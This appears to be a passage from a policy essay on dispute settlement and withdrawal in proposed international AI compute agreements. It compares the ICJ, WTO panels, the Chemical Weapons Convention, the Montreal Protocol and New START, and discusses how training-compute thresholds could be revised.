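An AI developer could also divide a forbidden project into steps that each look lawful. Ten successive post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay within the limit but together use nine times the limit. Neither AI text has a rule for when successive runs count as one. The agency or the technical body would at least learn of all ten, because Parties must report to it every run above 10^22 FLOP.

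### The International Court of Justice

Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states in a dispute must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The Executive Council may offer its help, urge the states to begin the settlement process and recommend a time limit. The states can also take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only if both consent. With the UN General Assembly's permission, the convention's bodies may ask the court for an advisory opinion.

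No state has brought a case this way, and the OPCW has never asked for an opinion. When Russia disputed the legality of letting the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks, the members settled the matter by vote. Scher and colleagues modelled their Council's role on Article XIV but left out the court.

The International Court of Justice has ruled on disputes about the use of force. In 1987 and 1988 American forces destroyed several Iranian oil platforms, which the United States called self-defence after attacks on ships. Iran sued in 1992 under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. In 2003, 15 years after the last attack on the platforms, the court found that self-defence did not justify the American attacks, but it refused Iran compensation because the attacks had not violated the treaty's protection of trade.

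The International Court of Justice can issue interim orders much faster than final judgments. Ukraine obtained one 18 days after it sued Russia in February 2022, but Russia ignored the order to halt its invasion. A state that wins a final judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but a permanent member can veto the request. A state can also end the treaty that gives the court its authority. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods from its sanctions on Iran, and the United States announced the same day that it would terminate the 1955 treaty under which Iran had sued.

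Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. An AI treaty would therefore need a clause in which every Party consented in advance to the court's jurisdiction, and the United States and China would probably refuse such a clause.

### Panels at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) consented in advance to having panels rule on their disputes, and they have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995. After 60 days of talks, the complaining government can demand a panel, normally of three experts. The panel goes ahead unless every member, including the one that asked for it, agrees to stop it. The same rule applies to adopting the panel's report, so the loser cannot block the ruling alone.

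If the loser of a World Trade Organization dispute does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to impose trade penalties, which arbitrators limit to the harm done. In 2019 they allowed the United States to penalise $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus. A year later they allowed the European Union to penalise about $4 billion of American trade a year over subsidies to Boeing. Arbitrators could judge a cut in chip deliveries in the same way, by comparing the harm it causes with the seriousness of the violation. They would have to work faster, since both aircraft cases began in 2004 and took at least 15 years to reach this stage.

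Until 2019 the loser could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had seven judges, three of whom heard each case. All WTO governments must agree on appointments, and from 2017 the United States blocked them, complaining that the judges missed deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. A losing government can still file one, and because nobody can hear it, the panel's report does not take effect. More than 50 WTO members, including the European Union and China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves.

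Security cases further strained the WTO's dispute system. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs, which the United States had defended on security grounds. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions, and appealed. Also in December 2022, China filed a complaint against American controls on chip exports, and the United States responded similarly. Signatories to an AI agreement would raise the same objection in almost every dispute.

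In their 2020 Phase One trade agreement, the United States and China chose to settle disputes without judges. A complaint goes from designated officials up to ministers. If they cannot agree, the complaining government may respond in proportion, and the other may not retaliate if it accepts that the response was made in good faith. Otherwise, its remedy is to leave the agreement. Article XII of the AI texts contains a similar promise not to retaliate, but it covers sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks, not trade measures.

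### Choosing a body for each dispute

Technical experts are best placed to resolve disputes about facts. Each side could appoint engineers to a panel, with a chair drawn by lot from a list agreed in advance. The panel would need access to the site's records and a place to rerun the computations, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and his co-authors propose. If the chips had to stay off until the panel reported, the host would have a reason to hand over the records. A deadline of a few days would limit the cost of idle chips and discourage false accusations.

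Questions of interpretation are easier to settle before a run starts. A standing panel of lawyers and engineers could give companies binding answers in advance, as some tax authorities do. Both AI texts have a research division that answers questions about which research is forbidden, but neither has an equivalent body for training runs. The company in the earlier example could have asked such a panel whether to count the generated answers. If the panel later adopted a stricter reading, it should apply only to new runs, because a government will defend a company more stubbornly if it followed the rules as it reasonably understood them.

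Disputes about a response usually arise after the damage is done, so the tribunal needs the power to award compensation. It could make a Party that destroyed a data centre without good reason pay for it. It could also order a supplier to resume deliveries. The major powers might accept such rulings on supply cuts and mistaken shutdowns, where the sums are limited, but they are much less likely to let arbitrators judge a military attack.

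A dispute panel is useless if one government can block every appointment to it. The agreement could keep members in office until their successors take over, or fill vacancies by lot, two safeguards that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body lacked.

### Disputes over a moving threshold

Better algorithms would force the Parties to repeatedly renegotiate the agreement's most important numbers. The Director-General's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so a deadlock in the Council restores the old threshold. In the November version, either the United States or China could cause that deadlock alone.

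A sudden change would also affect companies with training runs under way. Suppose an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP takes 23 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the tenth day, the Director-General lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which the run will pass on the fifteenth. Neither text has a rule on whether the run could still finish under its earlier approval. If approved runs could always finish, companies would rush to get approvals before each expected cut. A short grace period would limit this, and the agency could still stop a run that showed dangerous abilities.

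Governments may also argue that a change exceeds the Director-General's powers. Under New START, the commission could agree on technical changes, but not changes that affected the Parties' substantive rights or obligations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010). The AI texts also require a formal amendment for fundamental revisions, but they treat any change to the thresholds as technical, however large. If the ceiling fell to 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 could exceed it in three days. No court or panel could rule that such a cut went beyond the agreement's purpose.

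The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, which members used after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals. Russia objected and made its own proposal. The members adopted amended versions of both in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. If algorithms had improved threefold a year over those 20 months, the compute needed for a given AI ability would have fallen about sixfold.

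The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a better model. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits take effect six months later and bind even the members who voted against them. In practice, members have relied on consensus, but a government that refuses to compromise knows the others could outvote it. Independent panels of scientists and engineers advise the members on what is feasible.

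An AI agreement could go further and adopt a formula in advance, under which a technical panel would measure each year how much algorithms had improved and the ceiling would fall by the same factor. Governments would then argue about the measurement. If one side's experts found that algorithms improved twofold a year and the other's found fourfold, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall after two years to 2.5 × 10^23 under the first estimate and to about 6 × 10^22 under the second. Using the median of several independent estimates would make it harder for one government to distort the result.

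Officials of the agency or the technical body would get some of the evidence by testing the models that companies train under supervision, as both AI texts allow. But new ways of prompting can also make an old model much more capable, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a lower ceiling on training would not help with that.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that loses a dispute can withdraw. Most arms control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" have endangered the state's supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. Both AI texts repeat this formula but add much stricter conditions.

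| Agreement | Notice | What the leaving state must do | States that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | explain its reasons to the other Parties and the Security Council | North Korea |
| 1987 missile treaty | 6 months | explain its reasons | United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | explain its reasons to the other Parties and the Security Council | none |
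| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | give written notice | none |
| Both AI texts | 12 months | surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment | – |

North Korea kept the nuclear facilities it had built as a member. Requiring a withdrawing state to surrender its chips is meant to prevent the same outcome with AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. American nuclear cooperation agreements are a partial precedent. They let the United States demand the return of what it supplied if the partner tests a nuclear weapon or ends international safeguards, though they do not ensure that the partner will comply.

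Timing is also a problem, because the chips must be removed within the 12 months but neither text sets a date for removing the first of them. If the leaving state kept 100,000 H100-equivalents running for the whole year, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to exceed even the loosest ceiling in the proposals. The agreement would still forbid such a run during the notice period, but a departing government would have little reason to comply. It would be safer to switch off the large clusters when the notice arrives and remove them later.

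Other states could probably force a small country that depended on imported chips to surrender them. They could stop deliveries and impose sanctions, and any chips the country kept would slowly become obsolete. Forcing the United States or China would be much harder. A state with a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would have to give up equipment worth more than $150 billion at 2025 prices, and no other state could take it by force without risking a nuclear war.

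Scher and colleagues list stronger safeguards they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install killswitches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, use chips that stop working without licences from several states, or keep important facilities in third countries. Governments would have to agree on any of these long before a dispute. Killswitches would also be dangerous in a crisis, since a government that expected its rival to use one might use its own first.

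A state may be able to stop inspections without withdrawing. Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START six months later, but it never formally withdrew. Neither AI text mentions suspension, so a government could try to shut out inspectors without triggering the duty to surrender its chips. The rule on failed verification would still require it to power off the chips at declared sites, but nobody outside could confirm that it had. The agreement could close this gap by treating any suspension of inspections as notice of withdrawal.
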